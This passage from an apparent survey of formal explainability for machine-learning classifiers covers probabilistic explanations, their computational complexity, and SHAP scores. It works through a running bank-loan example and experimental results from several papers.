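| Anchors | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues, same number of pixels as Anchors | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| Wang and colleagues, 10 pixels | 0.99 | 3.11 |
| Wang and colleagues, 20 pixels | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| Wang and colleagues, 30 pixels | 1.00 | 3.75 |

Ten pixels out of 784 were enough to make the decision almost certain. Most of the chosen pixels were in the upper part of the image, which makes sense because a 3 and a 5 have the same curve at the bottom. Some were black pixels where the other digit would have had ink. Anchors took 454 seconds per image on average. Wang and colleagues' method, using 16 processor threads, took 45 seconds for explanations of the same size and 347 seconds for 30-pixel explanations.

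The SDPs in the table are estimates, because computing the exact SDP is intractable here. For each explanation, the researchers drew 10,000 images from the circuit and counted how many kept the decision, so random error is small. A bigger concern is that the circuit used to evaluate the explanations also guided the search in the other method but not in Anchors. The 0.95 target for Anchors applied to its own altered copies of each image, not to images drawn from the circuit.

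The second experiment measured how much shorter explanations become when they no longer have to be certain. It used Adult, a dataset of census records, and a forest that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Wang and colleagues removed three of the fourteen features so that they could search exhaustively for the smallest certain explanations.

| Explanation | Average number of features | Average SDP |
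|---|---|---|
| Smallest certain explanation | 4.30 | 1 |
| Anchors | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Wang and colleagues, about the size of Anchors | 2.17 | 0.97 |
| Wang and colleagues, at most 1 feature | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, at most 2 features | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, at most 3 features | 2.99 | 0.98 |

Requiring 95% probability instead of certainty makes the explanation less than half as long. Anchors did as well as Wang and colleagues' method on this dataset without any model of the features, so its poor result on images doesn't carry over to every problem. With one feature, the SDP averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so a single feature explained some decisions much less well than the average suggests.

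### Counting the paths of a decision tree

The SDP is tractable for a single decision tree, so a program can compute the precision exactly instead of estimating it. Izza and colleagues treat all inputs as equally likely, count the matching inputs on each path and add up the counts. Each path's count is a product with one factor per feature. The factor for a known feature is 1 if its value fits the path and 0 if it does not. The factor for an unknown feature is the number of its values that fit.

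Suppose the bank's tree tests Income, then LowDebt, then LongHistory, and only Income = 1 is known. The path for applicants without an income has 0 matching inputs. The path for applicants with an income and low debt leads to approval and has 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 matching inputs, because LongHistory can have either value. The two remaining paths, one approving and one refusing, have 1 matching input each. Three of the four matching inputs lead to approval, so the precision is 0.75.

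The calculation and the method that removes features one by one both take time polynomial in the size of the tree. To find a smallest explanation, Izza and colleagues use a solver. Each feature gets a switch that makes it known or unknown, a formula computes the path counts from the switches, and the solver searches for the fewest known features that still give a precision of at least δ. They consider an exact solution unrealistic for general classifiers because the problem is so hard.

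They tested both methods on up to 500 decisions per dataset. The table gives the average number of features in the smallest explanations:

| Dataset | Features tested on the decision's path | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 | Seconds at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase (spam emails) | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.16 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| adult (census records) | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.36 |
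| soybean (plant diseases) | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 0.95 |
| letter (images of letters) | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 18.28 |

A path through a decision tree contains features that the decision doesn't depend on, although people often treat the tree as its own explanation because anyone can read off the path. Even explanations that guarantee the decision are shorter than the path. Allowing exceptions shortens them much further for spam, but hardly at all for soybean diseases or letters.

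Removing features one by one took at most about 0.01 seconds per decision and produced explanations at most 0.2 features longer on average. Across all seven datasets and three values of δ, at least 96% of the explanations were subset-minimal. The theoretical problem with this method therefore seems to matter little for such trees, and there is rarely a good reason to wait for the solver.

The averages include many decisions that were already easy to explain. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) look separately at decisions whose fully certain explanations have more than seven features. For spam, the average length of these explanations fell from 10.0 features to 5.1 at δ = 0.95 and 3.1 at δ = 0.90. For letters, it fell only from 8.9 to 8.7 and 8.4, and finding the smallest explanation at δ = 0.95 took about 220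 seconds.

### Naive Bayes and compiled classifiers

Naive Bayes has no paths to count, but rounding its weights to whole numbers helps here, as it does in compilation. A program can then go through the features in turn and keep a table of how many combinations lead to each total. In the bank's points system, an applicant with an income starts at 2. LowDebt makes the total 2 or 3, in one way each. LongHistory then makes it 2 in one way, 3 in two ways and 4 in one way. The threshold is 3, so three of the four combinations lead to approval. The program doesn't have to list the combinations, and the table stays small as long as there are few different totals.

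Izza and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, give the example of a classifier that predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from whether the person likes each of five stations. It predicts that a listener who likes only stations 1 and 5 is young. Three facts guarantee this prediction: the listener likes stations 1 and 5 and dislikes station 2. The method starts from this certain explanation and tries to shorten it at δ = 0.85:

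- Dropping station 1 leaves a precision of 6/8 = 0.75, so it stays.
- Dropping station 2 leaves 7/8 = 0.875, so it goes.
- Dropping station 5 as well leaves 9/16 = 0.5625, so it stays.

The resulting explanation is that the listener likes stations 1 and 5. The method starts from the certain explanation, which is quick to compute for naive Bayes, and only removes features, so the result is never longer.

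Izza and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, shortening an explanation only if it exceeded a target length. On a mushroom dataset, with a target of seven features and δ = 0.95, the average length fell from 10.3 features to 5.3, with an average precision of 96.6%. On a chess dataset, 36% of the explanations still had more than seven features even at δ = 0.90. The method took a third of a second on average with weights rounded to three decimal places, and the rounding left the classifiers' accuracy almost unchanged. With four decimal places, the time for the mushroom dataset rose from 1.3 to 10 seconds, because more precise weights produce more distinct totals.

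The same approach works for compiled classifiers, such as decision diagrams, on which a program can fix features and count inputs quickly. Izza and colleagues also show that fast counting is necessary. A program that could quickly find locally minimal explanations for every δ could also quickly count the inputs that receive the decision. It would check whether the empty explanation is good enough at different values of δ, narrow down the value at which the answer changes, and calculate the count from that value.

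One decision diagram classified loans using nine features. Explanations that held without exception used 8.0 of the nine on average, and allowing exceptions reduced this only to 7.8 at δ = 0.95 and 7.2 at δ = 0.90. Some classifiers have no short, high-precision explanations, whatever the search method.

### Which inputs does the probability refer to?

An explanation with a precision of 0.95 covers 95% of something, and what that is depends on the feature distribution. For applicant (1,1,1), the three distributions used so far give different answers:

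| Feature distribution | Precision of Income | Features needed at δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all combinations equally likely | 0.75 | 2 |
| The bank's shares, independent | 0.85 | 1 |
| The two-group circuit, with income and debt correlated | 0.90 | 1 |

A uniform distribution requires no data, and the result depends only on the classifier. It is the share of all conceivable inputs that receive the same decision. But a uniform distribution gives combinations that almost never occur as much weight as common ones. In the radio example, the only listeners who like stations 1 and 5 and are still classified as old also like stations 2, 3 and 4. This is one of eight equally weighted combinations, so the precision is 0.875. According to the classifier's own probabilities, however, such listeners are very rare, and the precision is 0.998. At δ = 0.95, the uniform distribution therefore requires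 a third station in the explanation, although it makes almost no difference in reality.

Assuming that all combinations are equally likely can also overstate the precision. The bank refuses applicant (0,0,0), and a short credit history explains this with a precision of 0.75 under that assumption. Among the bank's actual applicants the precision is only 0.58, because most of them have an income and most have low debt.

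Anchors uses a local distribution of altered copies of one input. This suits a user who wants to know how the classifier behaves near that input, but Wang and colleagues object that some of the copies may be improbable or even impossible. The training data contained nothing like such copies, so the classifier's decisions about them are weak evidence of how it classifies real inputs.

These differences make published comparisons hard to interpret. On the census data, Wang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.98 for Anchors, using a learned distribution. Izza and colleagues, who explained a decision tree trained on the same dataset and weighted all inputs equally, measured 0.77. When they had Anchors sample uniformly as well, precision rose to 0.94 for the same tree, though the explanations grew from 7.0 to 10.0 features. Much of the apparent failure on this dataset therefore came from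 judging Anchors by a distribution it had not used. On texture, a dataset of image measurements, however, its precision was about 0.32 with either kind of sample, and over 80% of the features it listed were not on the tree's path for that input.

Most users want to know how often an explanation holds for the inputs the classifier will actually receive. A learned distribution, like the circuit in Wang and colleagues' experiments, comes closest to measuring this, but it requires enough training data, and the stated probability is only as accurate as the learned model.

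Even with the right distribution, the exceptions may be spread unevenly. Income explains the approval of (1,1,1) with a precision of 0.85, and the other 15% are all applicants with high debt and a short history. Anyone who used the explanation to predict the bank's decisions would be wrong about every such applicant.

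## How hard is it to find the smallest explanation of this kind?

Finding the smallest probabilistic explanation reduces to a yes/no question: given a classifier, an input x, a level δ and a number k, is there a set of at most k of x's feature values with a precision of at least δ? Anyone who could answer this quickly could find the smallest size by trying k = 0, 1, 2, ... until the answer is yes.

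Most of the theory assumes yes/no features and treats every unknown feature as a fair coin toss. Under these assumptions, income alone explains the approval of applicant (1,1,1) with a precision of 0.75. The smallest explanation has k = 1 feature for δ = 0.75 and k = 2 features for δ = 0.8.

### Choosing and counting

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proved that this problem is NP^PP-complete for every δ that is at least 0.5 and less than 1. Their proof covers classifiers written as logical formulas, which neural networks can simulate.

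The NP part of the difficulty comes from choosing the set, since 100 features give about 75 million sets of five. The PP part comes from counting, because the precision of one such set is the fraction of the 2⁹⁵ ways to fill in the other features that keep the same classification. At δ = 1, no counting is needed, because checking a set only requires ruling out exceptions.

The proof starts from E-MAJ-SAT, a standard NP^PP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether the first k variables of a logical formula can be set so that the formula is true for most settings of the remaining variables. For the bank's rule, with Income as the only variable to set, the answer is yes, because Income = 1 leads to approval in three of four cases.

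In E-MAJ-SAT one chooses values, but in an explanation the input has already fixed the values and one only chooses which to reveal. The proof gets around this in three steps:

1. It replaces each variable to be set with two features, u and v, and explains an input where u = 0 and v = 1. Revealing u now stands for setting the variable to 0, and revealing v stands for setting it to 1.
2. If u and v agree, the new classifier follows the original formula. If they disagree, an extra coin toss makes its answer yes half the time, so these cases can't tip the majority either way.
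3. It adds features that shift the required probability from one half to δ, and others that make it useless to reveal anything except the u's and v's. For example, it replaces a variable with the parity of three copies (whether an odd number of them are 1), which stays completely random if only one or two are known.

In the bank example, revealing only v = 1 leaves u equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance of approval is 0.75 if u is 1 and 0.5 if u is 0, so the average is 0.625. Revealing only u = 0 gives 0.25, revealing both gives 0.5, and revealing neither gives about 0.44. Only revealing v alone takes the probability above one half, which matches the answer Income = 1. A fast method for finding small explanations would therefore also solve E-MAJ-SAT.

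### Sampling solves only half the problem

Counting is hard mainly because a set's precision can be extremely close to δ. To tell whether the precision is 0.95 or 0.9499999999, one may have to count almost every completion. Hardly anyone who asks for an explanation would care about that difference.

Wäldchen and colleagues therefore allow a gap below δ in which either answer is acceptable. The answer must be yes if some set of k features reaches δ, and no if every such set falls short of δ by more than the gap. A program can then test a set by drawing random completions and checking whether the share that keep the decision is at least δ minus half the gap. To be right with probability at least 2/3, it needs 2 ln 3 / gap² completions, regardless of the number of features. For a gap of 0.05, that is 879 completions. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as desired.

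This deals with one set, but there are still 75 million to choose from. Wäldchen and colleagues also proved that accepting a somewhat larger explanation doesn't help. Unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), no polynomial-time method can guarantee an explanation at most d^(1−α) times the size of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Listing all d features already gives an explanation at most d times the size of the smallest, and the best possible guarantee is hardly better than that. For d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the factor d^(1−α) is about 500.

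The proof turns a logical formula into a classifier that outputs "yes" if the formula is true or if every feature on a long extra list is 1. All features are 1 in the input to be explained. Each variable of the formula gets several copies and counts as true only if all of them are 1, so a variable whose copies are unknown is almost certainly false. If the formula has a solution, revealing the copies of the variables that are true in that solution is enough to make "yes" very likely. If it has no solution, an explanation needs almost the whole extra list, which can be made far longer than the explanation in the first case. A method with a useful guarantee on explanation size could distinguish the two cases, so it would solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any values make a formula true.

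### Simpler classifiers and short explanations

Simpler classifiers can remove one source of difficulty and leave the other. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) brings together the known results. A linear model is a points system with a threshold, like the bank's.

| Classifier | Smallest certain explanation | Precision of one given set | Smallest probabilistic explanation |
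|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | at least NP-hard | #P-hard | NP^PP-hard |
| Decision tree | NP-hard | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Linear model | polynomial time | #P-hard | no polynomial-time method unless counting is easy |

For decision trees, checking a given explanation by counting is easy, but finding a smallest one is hard. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that no polynomial-time method finds smallest probabilistic explanations for trees unless P = NP, and that the same holds for subset-minimal ones when δ is below 1. This rules out a method that is fast on every tree, but a method can still be fast on most trees, as the solver was in the experiments described earlier.

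No fast method can guarantee an explanation close to the smallest size for every tree, either. Kozachinskiy showed in 2023 that the d^(1−α) barrier also applies to trees, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, even if the method is allowed to miss δ by a small amount. Fast methods such as removing features one by one may still do well in tests.

The problem probably remains hard even though people only want short explanations. Some hard problems become manageable when the solution is small, because the running time grows rapidly only with the solution's size k and modestly with the number of features d, as in 2ᵏ × d². Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite a 2023 result by Ordyniak and colleagues that this problem is "W[2]-hard" in the size of the explanation, even at δ = 1 and for neural networks in which raising an input never lowers the output. This means that, in the worst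 case, the power of d in the running time probably has to grow with k, as it does when one tries every set of k features. Going from 100 features to 1,000 raises the number of five-feature sets from 75 million to about 8 trillion.

Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their results describe the worst case, but they think the results suggest that any method better than a heuristic requires further restrictions on the problem.

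### An almost exact answer for linear models

Linear models are one such restriction. The best features are easy to choose if each unknown feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each feature's score is the absolute value of its weight, made negative if the feature's value counts against the decision. The best explanation with k features always consists of the k features with the highest scores.

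The bank approves applicant (1,0,1), whose scores are 2 for Income, 1 for LongHistory and −1 for LowDebt. Adding the features in this order raises the precision from 0.375 to 0.75 with Income and then to 1 with LongHistory. Adding the high debt last leaves it at 1, whereas adding the high debt directly after Income had reduced the precision.

Computing the precision exactly is still #P-hard, so Subercaseaux and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their method has three steps:

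1. Pick a target at random between δ − ε and δ + ε. A random target is unlikely to be so close to a true precision that sampling can't separate them.
2. Sort the features by score.
3. Find the shortest explanation that reaches the target by binary search, which halves the range of possible sizes at each step.

With high probability, the result is a smallest explanation for the randomly chosen target. The running time grows roughly in proportion to d / (ε²γ²), where γ is the permitted chance of failure. A bank that must not overstate the precision can set the range just above δ.

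Allowing exceptions can make such explanations much shorter. In one example, a model has 1,000 features, all of which are 1 in the input being explained. The first feature is worth 1,000 points, the others are worth one point each, and the threshold is 1,250 points. An explanation that guarantees the classification needs the first feature and 250 others. But the first feature alone has a precision above 0.999999, because when the other 999 are set at random, about 500 of them will be 1, and almost never fewer than 250.

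Such examples also show a weakness of the relaxed problem. A tiny change in the target δ can lengthen the smallest explanation by a factor that can grow almost as fast as √d. An explanation that gets close to δ is therefore not necessarily close in length to the smallest explanation for δ itself.

The method is also slow in practice. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the formula from Subercaseaux and colleagues requires more than a hundred million samples at every step of the search, and they call the method computationally expensive at these settings.

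The rule for choosing features also depends on the coin tosses. Suppose that 99% of the bank's applicants had a steady income, and that 70% still had low debt and 50% a long history. LowDebt alone would then explain the approval of (1,1,1) with a precision of 0.99, compared with 0.85 for Income. Income is worth twice as many points, but revealing it adds little because almost every applicant has it. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists when features have different probabilities, but they prove that for linear models with independent features, every locally minimal explanation is also subset-minimal.

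### Explanations for typical inputs

The hardness proofs use specially constructed inputs. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, avoid such cases by guaranteeing a good explanation only for most inputs, drawn uniformly at random. Their algorithm works with any classifier it can query, without access to its internals.

The size of the algorithm's explanations depends on the classifier's average certificate complexity, which is the average size of the smallest certain explanation over all inputs. For the bank, this average is 1.5, because four kinds of applicant need two features and four need one. With high probability, the algorithm's explanation has the required precision and its size is polynomial in this average, and the number of queries is polynomial in the average and in d.

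Koriche and colleagues describe the idea behind the result as learning a decision tree that imitates the classifier, then explaining an input with the features on its path through the tree. If the tree and the classifier disagree on 1% of all inputs, at most 10% of inputs follow paths where the two disagree more than 10% of the time.

However, a person who asks about a particular decision may belong to that tenth, and a polynomial bound on size allows explanations much longer than the smallest. The result is therefore more useful for auditing a classifier on many inputs than for explaining a single decision to a rejected applicant.

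### Weights instead of a set of features

Koriche and colleagues also replace the set of features with an explanation that gives each feature a weight, allowing at most k nonzero weights. This also works for models that output numbers, such as one that sets interest rates. In their example, a customer pays 8% interest. A low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history +11, so the customer learns the direction and size of each effect.

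The weights must satisfy an anchoring condition, which requires the contributions to add up to exactly the model's output for the input being explained, as in −3 + 11 = 8 here. With features coded as +1 and −1, the condition is w · x = f(x), where w · x is the sum of each weight times its feature.

There are two ways to measure the error of such an explanation. Relevance error is calculated only over inputs z for which w · z = w · x, which the explanation can't distinguish from x. For a classifier that outputs +1 or −1, it is the probability that such an input gets a different decision from x. Minimising relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Fidelity error is the average of ¼(w · z − f(z))² over all inputs near x, and is easy to estimate from samples.

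"Near" depends on a number σ. A random neighbour keeps each of x's features with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−σ)), so σ = 0 gives fair coin tosses and σ = 1 changes about 27% of the features. Koriche and colleagues prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error

A neighbour z agrees with x on all k weighted features with probability at least 1 / (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ, and this agreement implies w · z = w · x. The anchoring condition makes the explanation output f(x) for every neighbour with w · z = w · x, so both measures assign that neighbour the same error. The average error within this group is at most the average over all neighbours divided by the group's share of them.

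For k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. At σ = 1, a fidelity error of 0.02 therefore guarantees a relevance error below 0.1. The bound works in one direction only, because an explanation can be right about the inputs that match it and still have a high fidelity error if it describes the other inputs badly. The search may overlook such an explanation.

Two algorithms minimise the fidelity error on a sample of neighbours. The exact one uses a mixed-integer solver, which handles yes/no choices about features together with numerical weights. The fast one, iterative hard thresholding, alternates between adjusting all the weights to reduce the error and moving to the nearest set of weights that satisfies the anchoring condition and has at most k non-zero entries. Its guarantee is weak, since for k = 5 and σ = 1 it allows a fidelity error on the sample about 500 times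 the minimum.

In practice, the fast algorithm came within 6% of the exact one. Koriche and colleagues tested both on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, with ten inputs per dataset, k = 5 and σ = 1. They compared them with LIME and MAPLE, two established methods that fit a linear model around an input. The table shows relevance errors for five of the classification datasets:

| Dataset | Yes/no features | Exact | Fast | LIME |
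|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 20 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.137 |
| Adult (census records) | 42 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.136 |
| Nomao (matching of place records) | 149 | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.405 |
| Musk (molecules) | 644 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.133 |

LIME had a higher relevance error than the exact algorithm on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. It violated the anchoring condition in all 160 tasks. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, its output for the input being explained was off by more than 1, which is half the distance between the two classes. MAPLE isn't in the table because it doesn't limit the number of features, and it used about 600 on average on the largest dataset.

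LIME often had the lower fidelity error, but Koriche and colleagues show that this advantage grows the more LIME violates the anchoring condition. More data didn't help LIME. On the four datasets where they varied the sample size, their algorithms had lower relevance errors with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithms, because they were designed for relevance error, whereas LIME's weights were not meant to satisfy w · x = f(x). The results also varied a lot between inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.13 for the exact algorithm on COMPAS. On Nomao, even the best explanations failed for more than a fifth of the matching inputs, far from the 95% precision users might ask for.

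The fast algorithm took at most 0.14 seconds per explanation on a graphics processor. The exact algorithm proved its answer optimal on every task with up to 69 yes/no features, but on only 2 of the 60 tasks with 149 or more. On those larger tasks, it usually reached its two-minute limit.

### One explanation for the whole classifier

A global explanation is a single set of features for all of a classifier's decisions. Koriche and Bounia's *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* measures its quality by drawing a random input and then a second one that agrees with it on the chosen features. The set's global relevance is the probability that both inputs get the same decision.

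With fair coin tosses, the bank's classifier gives these values:

| Features in the set | Global relevance |
|---|---|
| none | 0.531 |
| LowDebt | 0.563 |
| Income | 0.813 |
| LowDebt, LongHistory | 0.625 |
| Income, LowDebt | 0.875 |
| all three | 1 |

Adding a feature never lowers the global relevance. It can lower the precision for a single applicant, as it did when high debt was added to income in the explanation for (1,0,1). But a global explanation averages over applicants with high and low debt, and splitting a group in two never makes decisions less uniform within the groups on average.

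This makes it easier to choose features. As with certain explanations, removing features one at a time produces a subset-minimal result. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove that this takes polynomial time in settings, including decision trees, where finding a subset-minimal explanation for a single input is NP-hard.

If the features are independent, global relevance is also supermodular, which means that a feature's contribution never shrinks as the set grows. For example, adding LowDebt raises relevance by 0.031 when the set is empty and by 0.063 when it contains Income. Bassan and colleagues show that when the features are independent and the distribution covers only a fixed number of inputs, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the most helpful feature finds a global explanation whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. No such guarantee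 is possible when explaining a single input.

Koriche and Bounia object that a small collection of inputs covers a negligible fraction of the possible inputs to a classifier with many features. They allow every combination of feature values, still assume that the features are independent, and fix the explanation's size k instead of the required relevance.

Their method is based on Fourier analysis, which writes the classifier as a weighted sum of simple patterns. With outputs and features coded as +1 and −1, and fair coin tosses, each pattern is the product of some of the features. The bank's rule has a weight of ¾ on Income alone and ±¼ on each of the other seven patterns, including the constant one. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and

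global relevance = ½ × (1 + sum of squared weights on patterns within the set)

For Income, the relevant patterns are the constant and Income itself, so the result is ½ × (1 + 1/16 + 9/16) = 0.8125, as in the table. One list of weights is therefore enough to judge every possible set. Since the squares add up to 1, only a few weights can be large, and the many small ones hardly matter for a small set. The algorithm uses this in three steps:

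1. Find the large weights. It divides the patterns into groups, estimates each group's total squared weight by querying the classifier, and discards groups with little weight before dividing the rest further.
2. Drop every feature that plays little part in the patterns found.
3. Try all sets of up to k of the remaining features and return the best.

With high probability, the global relevance is within a chosen ε of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in d and in (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can have. The factor (ck/ε)ᵏ grows rapidly with k but does not involve d. W[2]-hardness makes such a running time unlikely for single inputs. Even so, with yes/no features, each increase of k by one multiplied the number of queries by about 4.2, and going from two to six values per feature multiplied it by 101.

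The greedy method does poorly when features help only in combination. Koriche and Bounia built a classifier that returns a positive whenever one particular feature is 1 and otherwise depends on the parity of several others. Greedy selection picks that one feature and usually stops, because no other feature helps by itself. It ended with an error of 0.25 in 28 of 30 runs with k of 3 or more, while the Fourier method found the perfect set in all 40 of its runs.

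On real data, the difference was much smaller. Koriche and Bounia trained neural networks on nine datasets with 8 to 20 yes/no features and searched for explanations of one to five features. The Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, and the greedy method in 211. But the relevance of the greedy method's sets was never more than 0.018 below the optimum, and the greedy method took a fraction of a second. On the five datasets they report in detail, the Fourier method took between 4 and 41 minutes for five features. For most such datasets, greedy selection seems good enough.

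The formal guarantee offers little assurance about these experiments, because they used ε = 0.35 and a hundredth of the samples that the proof requires. That ε is a loose tolerance, since the error can't exceed 0.5 even with no features. With around 60 features, a run takes several hours, and the influence can be spread so thinly across them that none survives the second step.

The assumption that features are independent may matter more. For the COMPAS data, the best three-feature explanation was being over 31, having more than two prior offences, and being in the age category under 25. Nobody is both over 31 and under 25, but a distribution with independent features includes such people, so the measured relevance partly depends on decisions about defendants who can't exist. Koriche and Bounia call Bayesian networks and probabilistic circuits the natural way to account for dependencies between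 features, but no one has yet extended the method to them.

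## How can each feature's share, or a realistic way to flip a decision, be computed?

A probabilistic explanation picks out a few features but doesn't show how much each contributes. Feature attribution methods assign a number to every feature's contribution. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

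### Dividing the credit for a decision

SHAP reveals an input's features one at a time. The value v(S) of a set of revealed features S is the expected prediction given those features. A feature's contribution is the change in value when it is revealed, and its SHAP score is its average contribution over all possible orders:

SHAP(i) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain feature i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), with the bank's independent features, the six orders give these contributions:

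| Order | Income | LowDebt | LongHistory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, LowDebt, LongHistory | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Income, LongHistory, LowDebt | 0.34 | 0 | 0.15 |
| LowDebt, Income, LongHistory | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0 |
| LowDebt, LongHistory, Income | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0 |
| LongHistory, Income, LowDebt | 0.40 | 0 | 0.09 |
| LongHistory, LowDebt, Income | 0.40 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0.38 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

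Every row adds up to 0.49, the applicant's score (1) minus the bank's average (0.51). LowDebt and LongHistory get equal shares because either one makes the other unnecessary.

The scores also depend on which output the bank explains. If it explains the applicant's points instead of the decision, Income gets 0.8, LowDebt 0.3 and LongHistory 0.5. These add up to 1.6, the applicant's 4 points minus the average of 2.4. LongHistory now ranks above LowDebt because fewer applicants have it.

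### As hard as computing an average

A hundred features can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, too many for a program to go through one by one. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, if the features are independent, SHAP scores can be computed efficiently exactly when the classifier's average score can. One half of the proof is short, because the SHAP scores add up to the input's score minus the average, so anyone who has them can work out the average.

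The other half uses the fact that a set's weight in the SHAP formula depends only on its size. It is therefore enough to know v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on, where vₖ is the total value of all sets of k features. For the Income score of applicant (1,1,1), the calculation goes as follows:

1. Fix Income at 1, so that approval requires LowDebt or LongHistory.
2. Choose a number z and raise the probability p of each of the applicant's other values to (p + z) / (1 + z). The average approval rate under these new probabilities, multiplied by (1 + z)², equals v₀ + v₁z + v₂z².
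3. Do this for z = 0, 1 and 2. The approval rates are 0.85, 0.9625 and 0.9833, and multiplying gives 0.85, 3.85 and 8.85. Solving the three equations gives v₀ = 0.85, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 1.
4. Fix Income at 0 and repeat. Nobody is approved, so all three totals are 0.
5. Weight the differences by set size and multiply by 0.4, the probability of having no income. The result is 0.4 × (0.85/3 + 2/6 + 1/3) = 0.38.

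With a hundred features, this takes about 200 averages per score, whereas the formula sums over 2⁹⁹ sets. The theorem sorts common models into two groups:

| SHAP takes polynomial time | SHAP is #P-hard |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, with or without pairwise interactions | Logistic regression |
| Decision trees and regression trees | Naive Bayes classifiers |
| Forests that add up their trees' outputs | Neural networks with sigmoid neurons |
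| Regression circuits | Regression circuits followed by a sigmoid |
| Decision diagrams; deterministic and decomposable logical circuits | Arbitrary logical formulas, even in simple standard forms |

Exact scores for logistic regression are hard to compute even if all inputs are equally likely. However, its log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so exact scores are easy to compute if the user accepts an explanation of the log-odds instead of the probability.

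### One pass through a circuit

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a more direct algorithm for deterministic and decomposable circuits. The algorithm works upwards through the circuit and stores the totals v₀, v₁, ... for every gate. With Income fixed at 1, the bank's circuit is LowDebt OR (NOT LowDebt AND LongHistory).

NOT LowDebt has the totals 0.3 and 0, because it is true with probability 0.3 if the debt is unknown and false once the applicant's low debt is revealed. LongHistory has the totals 0.5 and 1. The inputs of the AND gate share no features, so any set of revealed features splits into one part for each input. For each k, the algorithm multiplies the totals for every pair of sizes that add up to k and sums the products, which gives 0.15, 0.3 and 0 for k = 0, 1 and 2.

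The LowDebt branch has the totals 0.7, 1.7 and 1 once the algorithm also counts sets that contain LongHistory. At most one input of the OR gate can be true, so the algorithm adds the two branches' totals and gets 0.85, 2 and 1, the same as before.

Arenas and colleagues show that the problem becomes #P-hard if the circuit lacks either property. For example, the formula (A AND B) OR (B AND C) is decomposable, but both parts can be true at once. Sampling can efficiently estimate how many inputs satisfy such a formula, but under standard assumptions, no comparable method exists for SHAP scores, even if every part contains at most two features and no negations. Finding out only which of two features has the higher score is also intractable.

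### When features are correlated

Correlations between features, such as income and debt, make SHAP much harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that under a naive Bayes feature distribution, SHAP is NP-hard even for a classifier that just outputs the value of one feature. Computing v(S) for one set requires dividing by the probability of the features in S. If the features are independent, that probability is a product, and the calculation above can include it. If they aren't, every set needs its own division, so the shortcut no longer works.

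The result also applies to probabilistic circuits, since they can represent naive Bayes distributions. Computing SHAP scores is still #P-hard when the distribution is the training data itself, even though a program can average any classifier's scores over that data in one pass. TreeSHAP, a popular program for decision trees, was published with a claim that it computes exact scores in polynomial time under such a distribution. According to Van den Broeck and colleagues, the algorithm was incorrect as stated, and their result implies that it can't be fixed unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

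One way out is to change the definition of v(S). In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compare three versions. Conditional SHAP is the one described so far. Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, ignoring what the known features suggest about them. Baseline SHAP fills them in from one fixed reference input. For applicant (1,1,1) and the two-group circuit, in which income and low debt tend to occur together, the scores are:

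| Version | Income | LowDebt | LongHistory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.344 | 0.080 | 0.037 | 0.46 |
| Interventional | 0.370 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.46 |
| Baseline, with (0,0,0) as reference | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 |

Conditional SHAP gives LowDebt a larger share because low debt is evidence of an income. Interventional SHAP treats LowDebt and LongHistory alike because the bank's rule does. It therefore describes the rule more closely, but it also averages over combinations of feature values that may rarely occur among real applicants.

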